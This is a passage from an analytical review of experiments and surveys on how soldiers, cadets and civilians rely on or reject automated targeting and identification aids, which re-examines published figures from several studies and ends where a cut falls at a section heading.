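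Whether people judge before or after seeing the aid's verdict could well matter. Those who judge first have already done the search, and accepting a contrary verdict means admitting they were wrong. But one study measured errors and the other measured a preference, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order.

Armed forces cannot always choose whether an operator sees the target or the aid's judgment first. When software searches hours of drone footage and flags a man on a roof, the operator looks at him because of the flag. A rifleman with a friend-identification device usually sees the target before using the device. If the order effect is real, over-reliance on the aid should be the greater danger for the operator watching the footage, and under-reliance for the rifleman.

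Dzindolet and colleagues also report that people disagreed with a perfect aid 87% of the time, an odd result that distrust alone cannot explain. People who ignored the aid and guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would disagree with it about half the time, so these participants did much worse than chance. That could happen if most of the slides contained soldiers too well hidden to see, or if people misunderstood the aid's signal. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often soldiers would reject a good aid.

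### Live fire with a rifle-mounted aid

Kogler tested a simulated friend-identification device on an outdoor range at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Twelve military police, all rated "marksman" or better, fired live ammunition from standard M16A2 rifles. In each run, 15 targets popped up one at a time, 75 to 200 metres away, and stayed up for three or four seconds or until hit. Ten had a tiger-stripe pattern that marked them as enemies, and five had US Army camouflage. Kogler told the shooters to fire on sight at every enemy and to minimize hits on friends and non-combatants.

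To query a target, the shooter pressed a switch on the rifle and heard "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. One version of the device identified all five friends. Another, which Kogler calls 60% reliable, identified three of the five and reported "unknown" for the other two. The shooters knew before each run which version they had. They also fired without a device, and they wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, the last being close to dusk. Adding up the results for the 12 shooters gives the number of friends they fired at, out of 60 in each condition:

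| Light through goggles | No device | Device identifies 3 of 5 friends | Device identifies every friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |

With the perfect device, nobody fired at any of the 180 friends. The shooters evidently believed "friend" when they heard it, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to rely on machines. The imperfect device cut the number of friends fired at from 83 to 38. Neither device significantly changed the share of enemies the shooters missed, which stayed at roughly one in ten.

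The devices did not slow the shooters down either. A query took 1.9 seconds on average, but shooters first fired at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with a device and 3.4 seconds without one. Kogler's explanation is that the device's answer saved as much decision time as the query added.

Kogler attributes the remaining friendly fire in the dark to misuse. With the darkest goggles, shooters said they relied more on the device than on their eyes, and they fired when it wrongly reported "unknown". The counts give this explanation little support. In each run with the imperfect device, it failed to identify two friends, and no shooter fired at more than two. If all 38 mistakes involved those unidentified friends, shooters fired at 38 of 72, or 53%, compared with 46% of all friends without a device. With the darkest goggles, the figures were 71% with the device and 68% without. The device failed to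 prevent these shootings, but people who could not make out the camouflage would have shot most of these friends without it.

A modest increase would also have been reasonable. Two thirds of the targets were enemies, so before querying a target a shooter could put the chance that it was an enemy at 67%. After an "unknown" from the imperfect device, the chance was 83%, because ten of the twelve targets that produced this answer were enemies. The shooters had instructions to avoid both errors but no guidance on how to weigh one against the other, so it is unclear whether 83% was high enough to fire. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the threshold is 90%, and 83% would fall short.

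The label "60% reliable" also understates this device's accuracy. If "unknown" counts as the correct answer for an enemy, the device was right for 13 of every 15 targets, or 87%. It never reported "friend" for an enemy, so the shooters had no reason to fear that trusting it would get them killed, as they might if the enemy had captured some transponders. The experiment is good evidence that an aid can help despite many errors if they are all of one kind, but much weaker evidence about an aid that makes both kinds.

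### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler's shooters knew in advance how often the device would recognise a friend. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied whether such knowledge changes what people do. They told some participants how reliable a simulated rifle-mounted aid was and left others to work it out for themselves.

They measured reliance by response bias, the term in signal detection theory for a person's readiness to fire. This avoids much of the trouble with counting errors, because the theory can be used to calculate how far a sensible person's bias should shift with the aid's reliability. If an "unknown" is an enemy 80% of the time and the two errors are equally bad, the shooter should fire unless what they see favours "friend" by more than four to one. If an "unknown" is an enemy only 67% of the time, evidence of two to one should be enough to hold fire. Someone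 equally ready to fire in both cases is not taking the aid's reliability into account.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than those who did not. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report of the Canadian defence project that included the Toronto work, Bryant (2009) adds that people's trust in an aid guided their use of it even when that trust was poorly calibrated. An army that leaves soldiers to judge a device's reliability for themselves should therefore expect them to act on that judgment even when it is wrong.

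Soldiers may forget a reliability figure they heard in a briefing, and it may be out of date by the time they need it. A later Toronto experiment, by Neyedli and colleagues, showed the aid's reliability on the display instead. According to Bryant, participants became better at telling targets apart when a graphical element degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when it showed the two separately. A combined display helps someone who has three seconds to decide and may never look at a second gauge.

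Researchers can display an aid's exact reliability in an experiment because they set it, but the figure is hard to determine in the field. On the platoon's evening patrol, the correct figure for "unknown" would be 25%, and the device could not calculate it without data on who was nearby and whose transponder had failed. If it still showed the morning's 100%, soldiers would be more likely to shoot their allies.

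Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 participants look for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. They presented the aid as either an expert or a novice, and it stated 75%, 50% or 25% confidence in its advice. A further condition had no aid. Participants were more willing to comply when the aid was both labelled an expert and highly confident. This helps if the confidence is justified but leads people into error if it is not, so a display with a wrong number could be worse than no display.

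Researchers are now working on similar displays for headsets that overlay information on what the wearer sees. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, criticise the usual methods of building and assessing trust, which often consist of qualitative assessments and explanations that people read away from the task. They argue that these methods suit soldiers and rescue workers poorly, because they are on the move and short of time. A headset could show the reliability figure where a soldier is already looking, but someone would still have to supply an accurate figure.

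### Random advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to advice they do not know is worthless. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

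After the participant had identified the target and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as programmed to process such images but capable of mistakes, and had told participants that the decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it agreed with the participant half the time regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant then identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

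In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates identified targets with either a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or a projection of it. They reversed 58% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept almost 99% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% in the trials where the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference.

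The second experiment had 423 online participants. They reversed 67% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants who saw a plain machine with cameras, which displayed its identifications in a text box, still reversed 65%. A humanlike body and conversation added only two or three percentage points. This matters for military software, which usually looks more like the text box than the humanoid.

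The drop in accuracy applies only to the trials where the robot disagreed with the students. In the other half, its advice changed almost nothing, so accuracy over all trials in the first experiment fell from 72% to about 63%. If the students' first answers were as accurate as usual in the trials with disagreement, the published averages imply that they reversed about 72% of their incorrect identifications but only about 53% of their correct ones. Students who kept their answers had initially been more confident, at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed their minds.

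#### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Judged by the result, it was, because participants would have done better to ignore the robot. It is harder to say whether they behaved unreasonably, because they had no direct evidence that its advice was random. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes a partner is equally good has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree, and should switch if they think the partner is better. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9.

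Twelve trials gave participants very little chance to realise that the robot was faulty, though the researchers suggest they might have, since it disagreed with them half the time and had said it could make mistakes. A robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree with a participant who was right 72% of the time in about four trials out of twelve, assuming their mistakes were independent. A random robot would disagree in an average of six. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the random robot as with the accurate one, and participants unsure of their own accuracy could conclude even less.

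The participants' real mistake was to assume competence without having seen evidence of it. Soldiers could easily make the same assumption about equipment their own army has issued, since they would expect someone to have tested it. The assumption would often be fair, but only in conditions like those of the test.

Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues infer that bad advice to hold fire may sway people more easily than bad advice to kill. If the same holds in combat, over-reliance would harm the operator's own side more, and civilians less, than the overall reversal rate suggests. The instructions also gave participants a reason to avoid sparing enemies as well as killing civilians, warning that enemies who escaped would go on to kill civilians.

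#### Memory for symbols and the identification of targets

Participants had to decide whether they had seen a tick or a tilde, and Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend this task to model how armed forces identify targets. They wanted participants to feel that the stakes were grave, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. Participants reported taking the task seriously.

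Once the symbol had gone, nothing in the photograph could show whether enemies were there. Participants could not zoom in, ask a colleague or wait for the drone to circle again. The experiment therefore measures what people do when an adviser contradicts an uncertain memory and they have no more evidence to find. It does not test whether people stop looking for evidence when a machine gives them an answer. Participants were in much the same position as an operator who has glimpsed a figure for half a second before it went behind a wall, but not one who has watched a house for two days.

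The symbols also had fixed meanings. A tick always meant an enemy, so a participant who remembered it correctly had identified the target correctly. A drone operator who clearly sees a man carrying a long object may still not know whether it is a rifle or a spade, or whether the man is a fighter. The robot's mistakes were also random and therefore unrelated to the participant's, so the experiment could not produce the shared errors that make agreement between an operator and a real aid misleading.

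The results also complicate the hidden-soldier studies' account of how the order of judgements affects reliance. Holbrook's participants judged first, like the students who preferred their own decisions to a superior aid's, but most of Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot when it disagreed. They may have kept their high opinion of the robot because they never saw it make a mistake. Deciding one case at a time, with an average initial confidence of about 55 out of 100, may also have contributed. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary the order of the judgements and the feedback about the aid independently, using the same images and the same measure of reliance.

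This matters for a safeguard that Holbrook and colleagues suggest, making people deliberate before they receive the machine's recommendation. Their participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it before the recommendation appeared. More time to choose might help operators who can use it to examine the target, but it would have done little for participants trying to remember a symbol they had seen for 650 milliseconds.

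## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Most volunteers in the laboratory experiments were students or members of the public, and few had any training in the use of force. Three recent experiments used military personnel or officer cadets instead. US Army cadets at West Point seldom followed an AI's wrong advice. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software had proposed it than when human analysts had. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions whether the labels on their screens were right, wrong or missing.

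None of the research teams found deference close to that of Holbrook's participants, who reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed. But the teams measured different things, and some of the published figures are misleading.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five images with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they identified ten more aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. The first five of these images partly obscured the aircraft, while the last five were harder and could hide one of the three features completely.

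In almost nine out of ten trials, a supposed team member then offered an identification. The message described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the conditions or still undergoing testing. The cadet could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong, even when it came from an adviser with "extensive testing". They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in nine countries in 2022.

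Members of the public changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice, and cadets in 14%. Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 11.6% and 6.5% without explaining the discrepancy, but cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures. Both groups switched about as often with an AI adviser as with a human analyst. In the lower set of figures, cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with an AI and 6.1% with an analyst, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%.

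Cadets switched more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was not (4.6%), while the public's rates barely differed. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets did take account of what they were told, which an army would want if the description were true. Here the description was false, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than a coin toss. The experiment could not show whether cadets would adjust to a machine's actual reliability.

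#### Advice followed and rejected

The researchers counted errors of reliance in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They counted switching to match wrong advice as automation bias, and failing to follow right advice as algorithm aversion.

| What the AI advised and what the participant did | Public (1,592 trials) | Cadets (516 trials) |
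|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, followed ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Wrong advice, rejected | about 653 | about 238 |
| Right advice, followed | about 78 | about 29 |
| Right advice, not followed ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The two middle rows are estimates that assume half the advice was right. By these estimates, the public followed about 18% of the wrong advice and the cadets about 8%. Both figures agree with the probabilities Kahn and colleagues calculated in a separate analysis.

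According to the paper, both groups were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, and whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them readier to take good advice. These conclusions probably rest on a counting mistake. The table is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. If 702 people each had five easy rounds, with an AI adviser in about 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The cadets' total fits in the same way. The table therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

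The cadets look much better after a rough correction. If 77% of their first answers were right, as in practice, right advice would have contradicted about 59 wrong answers, of which the cadets changed about 29. Wrong advice would have contradicted about 199 right answers, of which they changed only 20. The time limit may have made their first answers less accurate than in practice, but even if only 65% were right, the cadets would have accepted about a third of the good corrections and an eighth of the bad ones. These numbers are small, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change them noticeably, but they suggest that cadets could often tell good advice from bad.

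By the same estimate, members of the public changed their answers to follow wrong advice nearly twice as often as to follow right advice, so many of them probably could not tell the aircraft apart. The published counts also combine friendly aircraft mistaken for enemies with enemies mistaken for friends, so they do not show whether the remaining errors would have endangered aircrew or people on the ground.

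### Skill, training and the three-year gap

In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to an AI's, so switching to the AI's answer is not misuse. A cadet who has just scored four out of five has reason to keep theirs, so the two groups could have switched at different rates even if they had the same opinion of AI.

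The comparison group came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The study's results fit this explanation. Participants who had failed every practice round later changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

To account for the difference in skill, Kahn and colleagues held practice scores constant, along with age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's, with a margin of error from about 20% to 80%. This is evidence that skill does not explain the whole gap between the groups. But a practice score out of five is a crude measure of skill. A person who can identify 75% of aircraft will score three or less more than a third of the time, so adjusting for the score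 removes only part of the real difference in skill. The adjustment also does not account for attention. The cadets' course director invited them to take part and gave a small amount of course credit for finishing, so they may have tried harder than members of a survey panel.

The three years between the tests are another problem because chatbots came into everyday use in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point holds for a participant's initial answer. But the experiment measures how participants respond after an AI disagrees, and people who have since seen chatbots make confident mistakes may well respond differently. The cadets were also 72% male and all attended an American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and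 came from nine countries. Giving the same test to civilian students now would remove the gap in time, and choosing students who can identify the aircraft as well as the cadets can would reduce the gap in skill.

Even a perfect match would not show that West Point's teaching made the difference, despite the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Nobody tested cadets before and after a course, or compared cadets who had taken one with cadets who had not. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove an effect of training. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that effect, because participants' background in AI, which instruction should increase, had almost no relation to whether they followed wrong advice. West Point may also admit people who are already harder to sway.

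#### Is a little knowledge of AI dangerous?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because those who knew nothing would be wary and those who knew a lot would recognise its limits. To test this, they combined each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI into a single score. In their model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest score to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along this curve than the public, closer to the end where reliance on AI is well calibrated.

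The fall at the highest background scores is less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, and none of the 9,000 participants scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing. The public found the knowledge questions so hard that only 25 participants answered both correctly, and the study therefore provides little evidence about real experts.

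Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance when half the advice is right. A better measure is the share of switches after AI advice that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. Among participants who did badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to take, even if it does not make them take less of it.

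The larger study also found that participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred a half-trained AI to a half-trained analyst. A general liking or dislike of machines would not explain both results.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

Participants in the Israeli experiments decided whether to approve a strike that could kill bystanders, whereas in the West Point test no victims were specified if someone misidentified an aircraft. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky reported the experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid, then used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

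As noted in the discussion of moral buffers, participants approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers, especially when many civilians might die. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Still, it is much larger than the other two military experiments, and its participants were serving in a military that has used such software in war.

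#### What a comparison of sources can detect

The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the research question as whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI or rely more on human assessments. The experiments answer that question, but they do not show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because someone can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it too much.

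Suppose that human analysts and a decision aid each propose 100 strikes, and that 20 of each set would hit the wrong person. One group of officers approves 90 of the analysts' proposals and 80 of the software's, without examining any of them. Judged by their approval rates, these officers look averse to algorithms. A second group investigates each of the software's proposals, finds every mistake and approves the 80 sound strikes. Both groups have approved 80% of the software's proposals, but the first has, on average, authorised 16 strikes on the wrong person and the second none.

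To tell these groups apart, researchers would need to plant proposals they know to be wrong, along with contrary evidence that a careful officer could find. *Black Box Warfare* is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's output to a person's. But automation bias could still be common among people who would accept a human analyst's output even more readily.

The word "aversion" could also mislead. If the software did make more mistakes than human analysts, an Israeli officer who believed this would have been right to approve fewer of its strikes.

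Such a belief could also explain why the gap grew with expected civilian harm. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 95% likely to be genuine when human analysts propose it and 90% likely when the software does. If hitting a genuine target has a benefit of 100, the expected benefit is 95 for the analysts' proposal and 90 for the software's. An officer who approves any strike whose expected benefit exceeds the harm to bystanders would approve both proposals if that harm were 20, but only the analysts' if it were 92. The officer's opinion of the software is the same in both cases, but the small difference in credibility changes the decision only when benefit and harm are close. The gap could therefore widen at high stakes without any special fear of machines.

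The reluctance did not necessarily do harm, either. Refusing a strike spared the bystanders, and if the software was wrong about the target, it saved that person too. If the software was right, refusing left an enemy free to attack Israeli soldiers or civilians. Approval rates alone cannot show which case was more common.

#### Explanations as a remedy for aversion

Shereshevsky reports that providing more detail about the target eliminated the gap between software and human sources. The abstract makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features, which show the user some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

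This finding is useful to an army whose officers will not use good software. An officer who sees only a name and a score can do little except trust the system or refuse, whereas one who sees what the recommendation depends on has something to check. Explanations could therefore protect civilians as well as speed up approvals.

However, closing the gap does not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose that officers approve 70% of the software's sound proposals and 40% of its mistaken ones, and that explanations raise these rates to 80% and 50%. The officers are now less averse to the software, but they are hardly any better at telling sound proposals from mistaken ones, and they will authorise more wrongful attacks. If explanations instead raised approval of sound proposals to 80% and cut approval of mistaken ones to 20%, both the operator's own side and civilians would be safer. Overall approval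 can rise in both cases, so researchers who compare only that rate can mistake the bad outcome for the good one.

The added detail also must not depend on the same mistake the software made. If software recommends a strike on a man because of where his car has been, but he bought the car yesterday, a list of the car's stops makes the recommendation more persuasive but no more likely to be right. A record of when he bought the car would help the officer.

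Kahn and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that the most effective ways to reduce automation bias make people engage critically with an AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding explanations could therefore correct disuse in one unit and encourage misuse in another. An army that adds them because its officers reject good advice should also test how those officers respond to bad advice.

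### Australian trainees as remote gunners

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short video clips and decided whether to shoot. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a protected shelter 500 metres away and had to give covering fire to colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Under their briefing, trainees could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

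In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin, approached a colleague and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other set, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot only the people who produced a weapon. A third of the clips had correct labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects in a video feed and names them. Another third had wrong labels, and the rest had none.

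Each trainee saw 12 clips. After 54 trainees showed no response to the labels, the researchers suspected the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| Labels on screen | Clear footage (54 trainees) | Blurred footage (27 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
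| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The researchers attribute these percentages only to the clips with the rifle and camera, but the percentages average to the overall rates for both sets of clips, so they must cover both. None of the differences between labels is statistically significant. With blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, almost certainly by chance.

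#### How large an effect the study could have missed

Each percentage comes from about 216 decisions with clear footage and 108 with blurred footage. If the decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the benefit of correct labels over wrong ones would run from about −5 to +11 percentage points with clear footage and from −15 to +10 with blurred footage. These limits are approximate because each trainee made 12 of the decisions, so the decisions may not be independent.

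The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 11 percentage points with clear footage and 18 with blurred footage. It might therefore easily have missed an effect that would matter to an armed force, such as wrong labels causing one extra wrong decision in every ten. It was least able to detect an effect with blurred footage, where operators would have most reason to consult the labels. The results make a very large effect unlikely, however. In Kogler's range test, an imperfect device cut the share of friends that shooters fired at from 46% to 21%, and a change that big would probably have been visible here, at least with clear footage.

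#### The people with cameras

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be wrong. When asked about clear clips with correct labels, trainees said that the labels had not affected their decision in 52% of answers, that the effect was positive in 29% and that it was negative in 19%.

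Relying on their eyes worked poorly for trainees in the clips with the camera, which had an unusual shape. In clear footage with wrong labels, trainees had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle, according to the researchers' model, but only a 32% chance if the person had a camera. In blurred footage, the chance with a camera fell to 20%. Trainees therefore shot most of these people. Correct labels made no significant difference, although they might have been expected to clear up this kind of confusion.

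Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless say that trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that trainees with clear footage decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. But trainees should have fired in half the clips and held fire in the other half, so these rates would average more than 82%, and the overall rate was 77.6%. The figures fit only if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct and 68.9% is the share of decisions to fire that were correct.

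On that reading, the trainees fired too readily rather than hesitating. They fired in about two thirds of the clear clips, shot roughly four in ten of the harmless people and missed very few real threats. When the footage was blurred, they shot about half of the harmless people. Their errors would mostly have killed civilians and others who posed no threat, while their readiness to fire would have protected the colleagues they were covering.

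The trainees were also very confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong. An operator who is certain that a camera is a rifle has no reason to look at a label. Confidence was higher with blurred footage than with clear footage, but different people took part in the two rounds, and more of the second group had experience with similar scenarios.

It is harder to say whether ignoring the labels was disuse. When labels appeared, they were right only half the time, so a trainee who always obeyed them would have done worse than one who ignored them. In the camera clips, where trainees were right a third of the time or less, they would have done better by following the labels, but they had no way of knowing which clips those were. The experiment shows that people can disregard a label that would have prevented a wrongful killing, but not how they would treat labels that had proved right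 95% of the time.

### Why the experiments disagree

The West Point and Israeli experiments both compared advice from software with advice from people. Cadets treated the two alike, while Israeli personnel preferred people, plausibly because the stakes were higher for them. Cadets only had to name the aircraft, but the Israeli participants had to accept responsibility for a strike, and their preference for people was strongest when many civilians might die. However, stakes cannot explain all of the results. The Australian trainees had to choose between killing a stranger and risking a colleague, and they shot too many people rather than becoming cautious. High stakes seem to make people try to avoid whichever harm they are thinking about, which was harm to bystanders in the Israeli scenarios and an attack on their own side in the Australian ones.

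The tests differed in timing. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft and answered before they saw the advice, which may have made them more likely to keep their answer. The Australian trainees saw the labels while watching a clip of about 20 seconds, so they had to attend to the person and the label at the same time. A trainee who focused on the person's hands may never have read the label. The finding of "no effect" is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that trainees didn't read the labels or that they read and rejected them.

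Participants also differed in what they could use to check the advice. In the easier rounds, cadets had seen enough of the aircraft to judge whether a correction was plausible. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a vanished symbol, and they deferred far more often. This suggests that people defer when they have no evidence of their own, but Israeli participants with less detail trusted the software less. One difference is that Israeli participants could refuse a strike without deciding who the target was, while Holbrook's had to call each target an enemy or a civilian, however unsure they were. People who doubt a machine's advice may reject it if they can refuse to act, but may still follow it if they have to choose between two labels and have nothing better to go on.

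None of the three experiments tested a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, so the Israeli participants' reluctance is weak evidence about how readily a supervisor would veto an attack already in progress.

The participants also faced no consequences for mistakes. The cadets received the same course credit whatever they answered. Israeli personnel could refuse a strike without the risk of later learning that the target had attacked their unit. For the Australian trainees, shooting ended the clip early. Of those 81 trainees, 68 had played shooting games, but only four had been in combat. In service, a commander can question a refusal, and a long queue of targets leaves less time for each check. An officer who distrusts software in an experiment may still approve its targets within seconds in service, as operators of Lavender reportedly did, if refusing them takes too much time or courage.

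## Surveys and interviews with military personnel

American ground controllers direct air strikes on targets that may be close to their own position. A stray strike may kill them, so their opinion of an aircraft depends partly on how safe it makes them feel. In 2017, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that these troops did not trust drones to protect them. According to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers. They concluded that a crewed aircraft overhead gives ground troops a "warm fuzzy" feeling of comfort and confidence that a drone cannot provide.

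According to Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), the full study, Macdonald and Schneider's *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), found that soldiers favoured crewed aircraft when combat troops were under fire. This was awkward for the Pentagon, which planned to invest more in remotely piloted and increasingly autonomous weapons, as Macdonald and Schneider noted in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). But a drone such as the Reaper has a crew on the ground that chooses its targets, so the controllers' distrust of aircraft with nobody on board is only indirect evidence of how they would view weapons that choose targets themselves.

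A controller who waits for a jet while an armed drone is already overhead may leave a unit under fire for longer than necessary. That would be disuse if the drone could have done the job as well, but a survey of preferences cannot establish this. A reply in War on the Rocks says that allied forces in the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa kept asking for close air support from Predator and Reaper drones although other aircraft were available. It argues that these requests show a preference for drones, and that the crews' performance at Raqqa may have made the survey out of date. Requests made in battle are better evidence of behaviour than answers to a questionnaire, but the reply relies mainly on one commander's remark in a US Air Force news release. Commanders may also have wanted drones because they can stay overhead for hours, and still have preferred a jet when their troops came under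 fire.

Macdonald and Schneider argued that better drones would not remove the distrust. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that the drones of the time had limitations but predicts that troops will learn to trust them. Seeing drones perform well should reduce distrust caused by poor performance, but distrust caused by knowing that the crew is in no danger could persist however accurate drones become. Surveying the same controllers before and after a tour with a drone unit would help separate these explanations.

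### Serving beside armed robots

In early 2019, researchers surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports how willing the respondents were to deploy in a team that included one of four potentially lethal robots. The last two percentages in the table are calculated from other figures in the article.

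| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, unless an operator controls every function | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under an operator's control | 6% |
| Decide how to use force in predefined areas, without direct oversight | about 32% |
| Set and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input, and learn from its mistakes | about 47% |

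In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9% of navy respondents, 48.2% of army respondents and 50% of air force respondents were unwilling to deploy beside fully autonomous weapons. None of these shares is a majority, although Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling.

The robot that sets its own tasks is far more independent than a Harpy, which searches only for enemy radars. The robot confined to predefined areas is much more like the autonomous weapons that armed forces already own, and 51.7% of respondents were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it.

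Some of the reluctance may be a reaction to the word "robot". Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling to deploy even with a machine that an operator controlled completely. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to join a unit with remotely operated gun turrets, which the Australian forces already use. They also cite a 2016 study in which the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

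The respondents also rated the importance of 10 possible benefits and 13 risks of autonomous systems. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian personnel, allies and civilians as important, compared with fewer than 12% for reducing harm to enemy combatants and 26.5% for lowering costs. Among the risks, more than 86% rated targeting accuracy as important, and 83% rated safety as important. More respondents were concerned about loss of human control (75.5%) than about accountability (59.4%).

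Galliott and Wyatt warn that if a lieutenant does not want to deploy beside an armed robot, the platoon will probably not trust it either, and may ignore it or leave it behind. If the robot worked well, that would be a clear case of disuse, but the warning is a prediction about units that nobody observed. The respondents had little experience of service, though in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) expect this generation of trainees to be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically.

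### American officers and cadets

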